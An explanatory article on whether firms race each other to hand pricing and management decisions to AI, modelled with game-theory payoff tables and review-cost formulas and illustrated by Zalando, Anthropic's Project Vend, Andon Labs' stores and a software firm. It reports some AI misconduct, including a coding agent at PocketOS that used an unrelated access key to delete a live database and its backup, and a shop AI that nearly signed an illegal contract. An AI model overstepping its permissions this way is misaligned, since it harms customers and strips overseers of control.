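# The Red Queen race among firms to automate corporate decisions

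## What firms hand over to AI, and the ideas needed to analyse it

The Red Queen race to automate corporate decisions is a hypothesis about competition between firms. Companies are giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems a growing role in pricing, operations and management. According to the hypothesis, each company does this to keep up with its rivals, so the advantages cancel out and people end up with less control over business than anyone chose. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen runs as fast as she can but stays in the same place.

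The hypothesis claims that automating decisions benefits a firm, that rivals' choices push the firm towards it, that the gains cancel out, and that control is lost in the process. Any one of these claims may be false even if the others are true.

### From advice to full handover

Delegation means letting an AI system make a class of business decisions without a person approving each one. Human oversight is separate. It exists when people can see what is happening and have the knowledge, authority and time to correct a decision before it does harm. A firm can lose any of these four conditions while its organisation chart still shows a manager in charge.

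*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando, a large European fashion retailer, sets discounts in bulk. One program forecasts the week's demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. Another then picks the discount, from nothing to 70%, that should bring the most profit given the stock and the company's revenue target.

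At the mildest grade of delegation, AI advises. For example, a program would recommend a price to a manager, who would then set it. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tested this approach at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They built a model of each salesperson's past pricing and showed the salesperson its price in real time. Profits rose, even though the model lacked information that the salesperson had. A firm at this grade still makes the decision itself, but oversight requires someone who can tell a bad recommendation from a good one and has time to check. Without that time, people approve recommendations automatically, and the firm has in effect delegated the decision.

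Zalando itself is one grade further on, where AI acts unless overruled. The algorithm's discount applies by default. Category managers, fashion specialists who each watch one part of the range, can only replace it with a deeper one. In the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, these interventions made up about 7% of daily price observations and about 15% of revenue. The average product category holds some 39,000 items, so a manager with authority over all of them has time to review only a few. Other managers then approve the proposed changes in batches that can run to thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount fits the country's limits, and don't look at individual products. For oversight to work here, managers need a way to tell which of the 39,000 prices to review, in time to change them.

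Suppose instead that AI acts and people audit later. The price goes live, and staff review the log at the end of the month. The audit comes too late for boots already sold, so by the definition above it counts as oversight only of next month's prices. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the harm builds up and whether the firm can undo it. Zalando's program has fixed limits on weekly price changes and discounts. Such limits matter more the later the human check comes, because nothing else caps the damage until then.

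When AI sets prices on its own, nobody routinely reviews them. People choose the goal and the limits beforehand, and afterwards they have at most an off switch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) leaves open what should happen after someone presses it. A retailer would then have to price tens of thousands of products by hand, and the people who knew how may have left.

Engineers have drawn up finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the human's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The system contacts the approver only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission, and Feng and colleagues raise the problem of "meaningless approvals" at this level.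 Zalando's batches suggest that this problem arises easily even when people make the proposals.

People are also more willing to use software for a decision when they can veto its choice. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had laboratory participants play competing sellers over five long games. One hundred could hand all their pricing to an algorithm for the length of a game. Another hundred could take its price as a suggestion and change it in any round. Between 45% and 86% used the algorithm, depending on the group and the game, and use was higher where participants could override it. Use fell in both groups as they gained experience. The percentages probably mean little outside a laboratory, but the effect of the veto raises the possibility that a firm drifts from mild grades of delegation to strong ones without ever deciding where to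 stop.

Automating a task is different from automating a decision. RetailWire reports that a Walmart store carries more than 120,000 items and has thousands of price updates a week. Walmart says that replacing the paper tags by hand could take days, and that digital shelf labels cut this to minutes. Staff still review the price changes and send the approved ones to the shelf, so the labels replaced the work of walking the aisles to change tags. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, quote Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, as saying, "We price the product, not the person."

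Walmart's markdown system for online prices comes closer to delegation. According to eMarketer's *Digital shelf labels promise more connected stores, but pricing concerns remain*, it adjusts prices to predicted demand and shoppers' price sensitivity. How close depends on whether a person approves each markdown. The two kinds of automation are connected, because once a price can change in minutes, human approval becomes the slowest step.

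### The Red Queen, from species to firms

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the Red Queen to science in a 1973 paper. Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected the paper, and Van Valen founded a new journal that opened with it. Van Valen found that within a group of related species, the chance of extinction stays roughly constant, however long the species have lasted. If N₀ species start out together and go extinct at a constant rate λ, the number left after time t is N₀e^(−λt).

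This was odd, because one would expect species to become safer as they adapt. Van Valen argued that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also adapt, so it takes, in Carroll's words, "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". For example, prey become faster, predators become faster in response, and neither is better off.

Biologists have disputed both the law and the explanation. In a competing account, the Court Jester model, unpredictable shocks from the physical environment cause most change. Solé describes a compromise in which the Red Queen dominates over short periods and other factors, such as climate, over long ones. It is similarly hard to identify what drives change among firms. If every retailer adopted AI pricing within two years, we couldn't tell from the adoption figures whether rivalry had driven them to it or the software had simply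 become good and cheap for all of them at once.

Barnett and Hansen applied the Red Queen idea to organisations in 1996. A firm under competitive pressure looks for improvements, and those it finds make it a stronger rival, which pushes other firms to look for improvements too. Records of bank failures in Illinois fitted this account, with the qualification that recent lessons helped a bank survive, while lessons from the distant past tended to keep it relying on skills it no longer needed.

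Customers may benefit from such a race. Barnett (2014) gives the example of mobile phones, which have improved enormously even though their makers can feel that they are running in place, because the market judges each against the others. Barnett also estimated, from hundreds of firms over many years, that firms with rivals eventually perform better than they would have as monopolists. However, in *Why are some organizations more competitive than others?*, Barnett and McKendrick (2004) found that among makers of hard disk drives, large firms led the technology race but did not become stronger competitors the way small ones did.

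The economist William Baumol argued in *Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Growth* that a large firm dares not let a competitor outspend it on innovation, much as a country dares not fall behind a hostile neighbour's military budget. Baumol (2004), in *Red-Queen games*, then applied Carroll's Red Queen to both arms races and market economies. Parker (2016), in *Technological Change and Dynamic Equilibrium*, explains the mechanism, drawing on a later book by Baumol. A firm that stops its research saves money at first, but then its rivals' costs fall, prices follow, and the firm eventually has to leave the industry. So every firm keeps spending. New firms enter whenever profits look generous, until the cost of research absorbs the extra revenue and leaves an ordinary return, though customers still get cheaper and better products.

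A race among firms is therefore not wasteful just because their gains cancel out. Baumol's firms don't get ahead of one another, but their competition produces things that other people want. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives an example of a wasteful race, in which the trees of a forest grow ever taller to compete for light but collect the same amount on average and have taller trunks to maintain.

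Automated decisions could belong to either kind. If shops cut their running costs by letting AI set prices, and competition makes them pass the savings on, customers gain while the shops break even. But Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, worries that the race erodes people's ability to decide things without AI.

### Two firms and four payoffs

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to state the worry exactly. In a simple example, two retailers each decide whether to keep control of their pricing or hand it over to AI. A retailer earns R (the reward) if both keep control, T (the temptation) if only it hands over, S (the sucker's payoff) if only its rival does, and P (the punishment) if both do.

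| The firm's own payoff | Rival keeps control | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps control | R | S |
| Firm hands over | T | P |

The names are traditional and a little misleading, since nothing guarantees that P is unpleasant. What matters is the order of the four, and four orders concern us:

- Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S): handing over is best for each firm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept control.
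- Stag hunt (R > T > P > S): keeping control is best if the rival keeps it and handing over is best if the rival hands over, with both better off when both keep.
- Chicken (T > R > S > P): each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival.
- Mutual gain (T > P > R > S): both firms prefer that both hand over, so any harm falls on outsiders.

An experiment by Normann and colleagues can illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with numbers, though its sellers choose prices, not whether to delegate. Two sellers face 60 buyers who will each pay up to 4. If both sellers charge 4, they split the buyers and earn 120 each. If only one drops to 3, that seller takes every buyer and earns 180, while the other earns nothing. If both drop to 3, each earns 90. With only those two prices available, T is 180, R is 120, P is 90 and S is 0. Charging 3 is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is a firm's best choice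 whatever its rivals do. It earns 180 instead of 120 if the other seller charges 4, and 90 instead of 0 if the other charges 3. Two sellers who each make their best choice therefore earn 90 each, less than the 120 each would earn if both charged 4.

The calculation changes when sellers may meet again. Suppose that undercutting once earns a seller 180, but the rival then retaliates and the seller earns nothing in later rounds. Holding the price at 4 earns more as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three, and in the experiment it was 95%. Retaliation works here because each seller sees the other's price and can respond in the next round. It is less clear that retaliation would protect human control, because a firm may be unable to tell whether its rival's managers still have a real say over prices, and it cannot rebuild a pricing department quickly.

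The phrase "keeping up with rivals" implies that handing over is a strategic complement, meaning a choice that becomes more attractive to one firm as more of its rivals make it. In the table, a firm gains T − R by handing over if its rival keeps control, and P − S if its rival has handed over. The choices are complements when P − S is larger. This always holds in a stag hunt, where T − R is negative and P − S is positive, so one firm's move can give the next firm a reason to follow. In chicken the reverse holds, and each adoption discourages the next. In a prisoner's dilemma either gain can be larger, and a firm hands over in both cases. It may well say that its competitors left it no choice, but it would have handed over even if they were certain to keep control.

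The table also leaves out everyone except the firms. An external cost falls on someone with no part in the decision. In Parker's invented example of the opposite case, an external benefit, a firm spends $3 million on research when $5 million would be best for society, because it does not count the part of the return that goes to rivals and customers. When the effect is a cost, the firm does too much. Harm to the rival appears in the rival's payoffs, but harm to shoppers or staff appears nowhere in the table, so firms in a case of mutual gain could be content with a result that leaves everyone else worse off.

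A person in charge does not necessarily protect those outsiders either. In the pricing experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), advanced language models that designed pricing rules on their own reached prices comparable to those in the most effective of the human conditions. Human oversight as defined here lets people correct a decision, but it does not determine whose interests they consider when they do.

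Which of the four games firms are in depends on the size of their savings, their errors and the business they win or lose. Comparing R with T separates the stag hunt from the other three. In a stag hunt, a firm would leave people in charge if it were certain its rivals would too, so it lacks only that assurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, in chicken and in a case of mutual gain, it would hand decisions over to AI even with that assurance. So the test for any firm that says competition forced it to automate is whether it would keep human control if it were sure its rivals would.

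## What one firm gains and loses by removing people from a decision

Some firms would hand decisions over to AI even if their rivals never did, so a race isn't needed to explain their choice. Whether a firm is one of them depends on its net private return, v, which is what it saves by handing over a class of decisions minus its own expected losses from errors. This return excludes any effect on market share.

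Handing a decision to AI saves the wages of the people who made or approved it, less the cost of running the AI. It also saves time, since a price cut can't raise sales while it waits for a manager's approval. The firm can make decisions that it would never have paid a person to make, such as setting a separate discount for every item in Zalando's range. Software is also more consistent than people, which may be why profits rose at the aluminium seller.

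However, automated decisions can also produce errors, which may be rare but very expensive, and the firm remains liable for them. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an AI system that explains parental leave, calculates whether an employee qualifies and starts the request. If the system makes a mistake, the employer has to correct it and may not know whether HR, IT or compliance is responsible. The firm also loses know-how, because people who stop making decisions get worse at making them. In a 2025 IBM survey that Aquino cites, 60% of executives expected decision-making skills to erode, though this is only a forecast.

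### When review pays

Suppose AI proposes each decision and the firm is wondering whether to keep a person who approves them. Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, L the firm's loss from a wrong one, and q the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. Let c be the cost of a review and w the cost of waiting for it. Review pays when

pLq > c + w.

A firm that drops review saves c + w on each decision and loses pLq, so its net gain per decision is v = c + w − pLq. This gain is positive exactly when review costs the firm more than it saves.

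Suppose a company's AI system approves 100,000 supplier invoices a year and gets 2% of them wrong, losing an average of $200 on each error. Human review catches three quarters of the errors. It costs $2 per invoice, plus another 50 cents for the delay. Review therefore prevents 0.02 × $200 × 0.75 = $3.00 of losses per invoice and costs $2.50. The company should keep its reviewers, because they save it a net $50,000 a year.

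If the error rate falls tenfold, to 0.2%, review prevents only 30 cents of losses per invoice but still costs $2.50, so the company gains $220,000 a year by dropping it. Fewer errors also get through. The old system with a reviewer missed 500 a year, while the new one without a reviewer makes only 200.

An average loss estimated from one year's records can be misleading, however. Suppose that one error in a thousand costs $2 million. The average loss per error rises to about $2,200, so review prevents $3.30 of losses per invoice and pays for itself again. But with 200 errors a year, a $2 million error happens only about once every five years. In roughly four years out of five, the company's records would contain none, and review would look like a waste of $220,000. A firm that estimates v from one of those years will automate too much.

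The company could also review only some invoices. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggested automating the decisions the AI is confident about and moving people to the harder ones. If the improved system could flag a tenth of the invoices that held nine tenths of the errors, the flagged invoices would have an error rate of 1.8%. Reviewing them would prevent $2.70 in losses per invoice, enough to cover the cost of review even without the $2 million disaster.

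A reviewer can also do harm by overruling correct decisions. Moehring and collaborators studied hundreds of radiologists and an AI tool that, working alone, outperformed about three quarters of them. Radiologists who had the tool did no better on average than those who didn't. They gave its predictions too little weight and didn't allow for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information. Many of them probably did worse than the AI alone. So q should be the share of errors the reviewer catches, minus an allowance for the correct decisions the reviewer overrules.

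Losing know-how also lowers q. Suppose the company drops review, and after some years its staff would catch only a quarter of the errors. Then its suppliers change their invoice formats, and the AI's error rate goes back up to 2%. Review would now prevent $1.00 of losses per invoice instead of $3.00, and the company would be right not to bring it back, even though the AI makes errors at the same rate as when review was worth its cost.

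Oversight may disappear suddenly as AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having a Claude model, made by the AI company Anthropic, check a weaker Claude model's drafts against companies' financial statements. The reviewer could look up one line at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. It switched from nine to none as the drafts' error rate fell from 5% to 2%, near the break-even point for the costs stated in its instructions.

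*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a mathematical model of human workers. A small difference in the AI's quality, or in a worker's ability to spot its errors, can move the worker from checking the AI's output to accepting it unread. The worker also has less at stake than the employer, and so may stop checking while the employer still wants the checks. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer.

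### Why attention costs more as AI improves

The example assumed that a reviewer who costs $2 actually reads the invoice, but the company sees only the approval. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that keeping reviewers attentive therefore becomes more expensive as AI gets more reliable. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put the argument in a general form, and a simple version takes a few lines. An invoice comes out right if the AI was right or if the reviewer caught its error. Suppose the company pays R for each invoice that comes out right, and nothing for the others. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns R(1 − p) per invoice on average. A careful one earns R(1 − p + pq), but careful reading takes effort, which is worth k to the reviewer. Care is therefore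 worthwhile only if Rpq is at least k, which means

R ≥ k/(pq).

The pay must rise as errors become rarer because the error rate is in the denominator. If the reviewer values the effort of careful reading at three cents, the company must pay $2 per invoice when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and $20 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time. At the lower error rate, a reviewer who accepts every AI decision without reading is right 998 times out of 1,000, so the company is paying the reviewer almost entirely for the AI's work.

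Improving the AI therefore makes review much harder to justify, since it reduces the losses that review prevents and raises the cost of review. At an error rate of 2%, review pays if the average error costs more than $167. At 0.2%, the threshold is about $13,700, though it would be about $1,700 if attention still cost $2. The risk of a $2 million error raised the average to $2,200, which is now too low to justify a reviewer.

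Yin and colleagues prove that the pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/p under any scheme that pays a risk-neutral reviewer a fixed sum per correct result. Random spot checks don't help, because nearly every invoice the company checks is right anyway. Pay must also grow without limit under more elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy, but the proven minimum for these grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. In the example, that minimum would rise by about 60% rather than tenfold. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the worker can demand more for not shirking.

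The paradox depends on pay never falling below zero. If the company could fine the reviewer $20 for every error that slipped through, the threat would be enough to keep the reviewer careful at the 0.2% error rate, and a careful reviewer would expect to lose only about a cent per invoice. Dismissal is the nearest practical substitute, but it works only if the company discovers the error and can trace it to the reviewer. The model also leaves out professional pride, so it probably overstates how much a company must pay conscientious staff to stay attentive. Still, there is some evidence that attention slips. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

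Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, lists three ways a firm might respond: limit or delay its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. For the invoice company, less reliable AI would be a mistake. The 2% system lets 0.5% of invoices through with errors even with an attentive reviewer, and the better system makes fewer errors than that with no reviewer. A reviewer would have to catch more than nine in ten of the 2% system's errors for it to do better. Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that firms do better with AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know which work to check.

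Yin and colleagues propose that the company deliberately corrupt a small share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error found. With one planted error in every fifty invoices and a $2 bonus, careful reading earns the reviewer an extra 0.02 × 0.75 × $2, or three cents per invoice, which just covers the effort. The company pays this on top of a basic wage, and the amount stays the same however good the AI becomes.

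Planted errors work only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes. In their tests on survey and protein data, the method cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 70% to 80%. But they calculated the reviewers' behaviour from the model, so the tests don't show how real people would respond. Planted errors make attention affordable for the company that risks a $2 million error, but if the average error costs $200, review still isn't worth its basic wage.

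### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review inside a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted into the product. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

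Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Some of the increase happened for everyone at once and may not be due to AI, so AI's contribution lies between a factor of about 1.5 and the full 2.09. The changes also got larger, which is evidence against developers simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Spending on the main coding tool went from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

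The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. They still approved about half without comment, so the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these silent approvals a month.

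Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. One would expect both results if v were positive for ordinary code changes, either because human reviewers had been catching little or because the AI reviewers caught as much. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices the problem. The data do not cover outages, security holes or code that has become hard to maintain, which are the errors likely to have a large L. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

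The volume of work seems to have displaced human review more than any special trust in AI did. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the changes were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

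### Businesses run by AI

Several experiments have gone further and put AI in charge of a whole business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. At first the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the AI what it had paid for its stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. After these changes, the shop had few loss-making weeks.

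Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline. This AI approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to the two AIs sharing an underlying model, and therefore many of the same blind spots. The software company's AI reviewers could have a similar weakness if they run on the same models that wrote the code.

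The shop's profits don't show that full delegation pays, because people still checked every purchase, stocked the shelves and intervened when the AI made mistakes. The AI was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee stepped in. It also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs has since started businesses in the open market. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an AI called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. The store started with $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which draws on local reporting, put the balance at $60,000 after about five months, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. People still had a considerable role.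 A clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store." *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Andon's café in Stockholm, run by an AI called Mona, has done no better. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month or so the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers competently. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Andon's staff suspected that earlier orders no longer fit in the text the model could consider at once. In November, *Mona,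 the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

None of these businesses could be compared with a matching one run by people, and a café with ten customers a day couldn't pay a human manager either. The losses are therefore weaker evidence about AI's judgement than the headlines suggest. They do show that AI management has a running cost that a very small business may not recover. A retailer with millions of sales could spread the same cost over all of them.

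### Which decisions are worth handing over

For a single firm, v is most likely to be positive where decisions are frequent and small, and where the firm can spot mistakes quickly and undo them. The firm soon learns its real error rate, and limits on each decision keep the worst loss down. Zalando's weekly discounts and most invoices fit this description, and ordinary code changes probably do too, if the software company's experience is typical.

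A firm is likely to lose more than it gains by removing people from a decision when one mistake can do great and permanent damage. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies, hit a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. As Aquino recounts, the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which wiped out the company's live database and the backup in nine seconds. Rental companies lost their reservations, and thirty hours later the founder was still working to restore service. The founder had used a leading model and given it explicit safety rules, but nothing required a person to confirm the deletion.

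A confirmation step would have been cheap. If each check costs $1 of someone's time and catches nine in ten mistaken deletions, and a mistaken deletion costs the firm $100,000, the step pays for itself when more than one deletion in 90,000 is a mistake. A monthly audit would have come too late. A firm that lets an agent do most of a job unsupervised can therefore still gain by requiring human approval for the few steps that can't be reversed.

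Handing a decision to an AI is also risky where someone profits from its mistakes. The invoice example treats the error rate as fixed, but customers who discover a weakness will exploit it repeatedly. An error rate measured among honest customers is then a poor guide to v. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the vending machine, they talked it into giving away its whole stock.

The sign of v is hard to know for decisions such as hiring senior staff or choosing which products to develop. Mistakes may take years to appear, and by then the firm may have lost the people who could have recognised them.

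L includes only the firm's own losses. The reservations lost at PocketOS belonged to its customers, and the harm to them adds to L only through compensation, lawsuits and lost business. A firm that bears little of the damage has a smaller L, so it will stop paying for review sooner than one that bears all of it.

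## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or mutual gain: how the payoffs decide

The net private return, v, leaves out competition, which adds three more quantities. The lead gain, g, is the profit a firm gains by handing over control when its rival has not. The lag loss, d, is the profit it loses by keeping control when its rival has handed it over. The common loss, e, is the damage each handover does to every firm in the market, including the one that hands over control. A small model with invented numbers shows how these four quantities determine which game two firms are playing.

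### A model of two firms

Suppose two similar firms each earn 100 a year while people set their prices, and each must decide whether to hand pricing over to AI. Handing over changes a firm's own profit by v, which may be negative. If the rival has kept control, the firm also wins business worth g, while the rival loses d. Each handover costs both firms e, perhaps because shoppers come to distrust prices throughout the trade. If both hand over, neither is ahead or behind, so g and d disappear, but each firm suffers the common loss twice. A firm's profit is therefore:

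- R = 100 if both keep control
- T = R + v + g − e if it hands over alone
- S = R − d − e if it keeps control alone
- P = R + v − 2e if both hand over

If its rival keeps control, a firm earns T by handing over control and R by keeping it. The difference, T − R, is v + g − e, so the firm gains by handing over control when v + g > e.

If the rival has already handed over, the firm compares P with S. The rival's handover costs it e in either case, so that loss cancels:

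P − S = (v − 2e) − (−d − e) = v + d − e.

The firm gains by following when v + d > e. But when R > P, which means 2e > v, both firms would prefer that both keep control.

A firm can therefore want to hand over control even when both firms would be better off keeping it. It counts the business it would win and the common loss it would suffer, but not the business its rival would lose or the equal common loss its rival would suffer. If g and d are both 10 and e is 6, handing over benefits each firm if v is above −4, but raises their combined payoff only if v is above 12.

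*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) builds a similar table for companies deciding how much to spend on making their AI safe. It lists five conditions that help such companies cooperate: trust, large shared benefits from cooperating, large shared losses from failing to cooperate, little gain from exploiting a rival's restraint (a small g), and little loss if a rival exploits the company's own restraint (a small d).

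### Why the lead gain and the lag loss matter

If g equals d, the conditions v + g > e and v + d > e are the same, so a firm's best choice is the same whether its rival keeps control or has handed it over. Except in exact ties, that choice is dominant. Neither a stag hunt nor chicken can then arise, because in both games a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does.

A stag hunt requires v + g < e < v + d, so the lag loss must be larger than the lead gain, and e − v must fall between them. Chicken requires the reverse, v + d < e < v + g. A firm that says "we only automated because they did, and we'd have kept our people otherwise" therefore implies that, in its market, it stood to lose more by lagging than it would have gained by leading.

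Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the motive to exploit someone else's restraint "greed" and the motive to avoid being exploited "fear". Chicken involves only greed, a stag hunt only fear, and a prisoner's dilemma both. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. In the two-firm model, the lead gain adds only to greed and the lag loss only to fear.

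When g equals d, R + P equals T + S. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) uses the standard name for this condition, "equal gains from switching". It is a common simplification, but using it in a model of automation rules out a stag hunt by assumption.

The common loss hurts both firms, but it doesn't make either more inclined to follow its rival, because it enters both conditions in the same way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) makes the same point more generally, that a choice can harm other firms without giving them any more reason to copy it.

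This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the second handover does as much common damage as the first. Suppose a pricing scandal at the first automated retailer costs both firms 6 in lost trust, and a second automated retailer makes shoppers no more suspicious. With v at −2 and both g and d at 3, a firm earns 95 by handing over alone, 91 by keeping control alone and 92 if both hand over. That is a stag hunt even though g equals d. A stag hunt requires following to be worth more than leading, and a large lag loss is only the most obvious way for that to happen.

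The game can also change as the AI improves, because fewer errors mean a higher v. With e at 6, the ranges are:

| Lead gain and lag loss | Both keep control | Best choice depends on the rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10, d = 10 | v below −4 | never | v from −4 to 12 | v above 12 |
| g = 3, d = 12 | v below −6 | stag hunt, v from −6 to 3 | v from 3 to 12 | v above 12 |
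| g = 12, d = 3 | v below −6 | chicken, v from −6 to 3 | v from 3 to 12 | v above 12 |

In a market with a large lag loss, the stag hunt may therefore be temporary. While v is −2, each firm will keep its managers if it trusts the other to do the same. Once better software raises v to 4, trust no longer helps, because each firm would hand its decisions to the software even if it were certain that the other would not.

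### Five markets

The table gives one example of each game, and a fifth case in which the firms compete only for market share.

| Case | v | g | d | e | Both keep (R) | Hands over alone (T) | Both hand over (P) | Keeps alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 106 | 90 | 84 |
| Stag hunt | −2 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 100 | 95 | 86 | 82 |
| Chicken | −2 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 100 | 104 | 86 | 91 |
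| Mutual gain | 15 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 100 | 114 | 103 | 89 |
| Pure Red Queen | −2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 108 | 98 | 90 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns 6 more by handing over, whatever its rival does. It gets 106 instead of 100 if the rival holds back, and 90 instead of 84 if the rival hands over too. Both firms therefore hand over and earn 90 each, when they could have had 100 each. Explaining this to them wouldn't help, because each firm's best choice stays the same even if all of them agree that restraint would raise profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this point in its model of firms replacing workers.

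In the stag hunt, the AI costs a firm 2 more than it saves. A firm that hands its decisions to the AI alone earns 95, less than the 100 it earns if neither firm does, so it has no reason to go first. But if its rival has gone first, it earns 86 by following and only 82 by holding out. The market can therefore settle with neither firm handing over or with both doing so, because in either case a firm that switched alone would earn less. Askell and colleagues consider a stag hunt easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Any change to the payoffs that solves the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but some changes would solve only the stag hunt.

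In a game of chicken, a firm that automates its decisions alone earns 104. Its rival then earns 91 by keeping people in charge, but only 86 by automating too. Human control therefore survives in half the market without any agreement, though each firm would prefer to be the one that automates. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) describes a similar choice between an innovative technology and a conventional one. In one of its examples, a firm earns 2 by innovating alone. If its rival innovates, the firm earns 0.5 by innovating too and 1 by staying conventional.

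In the case of mutual gain, handing over decisions adds 14 to a firm's profit whatever its rival does, and both firms finish with 103. A firm could truthfully say that holding out would have cost it dearly, since it would have earned only 89. But it would be misleading for the firm to say it regretted the result, because both firms ended up better off than if neither had handed over.

A disagreement about the race between states to build very advanced AI depends on the same comparisons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In the two-firm model, great danger means a large e, which explains why a state wouldn't race if its rival held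 back, but not why it would race if its rival raced. For that, falling behind must be even worse than that danger, or a second racer must add little to the danger the first has created.

A table of four payoffs also treats handing over decisions as a single act, when firms do it gradually over years. This simplification can hide important differences. Leibo and colleagues trained software agents on two games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack, and both came out as prisoner's dilemmas when reduced to four payoffs. Yet the same factor encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. Two industries with the same payoffs could likewise respond differently to the same change.

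### When market-share gains cancel

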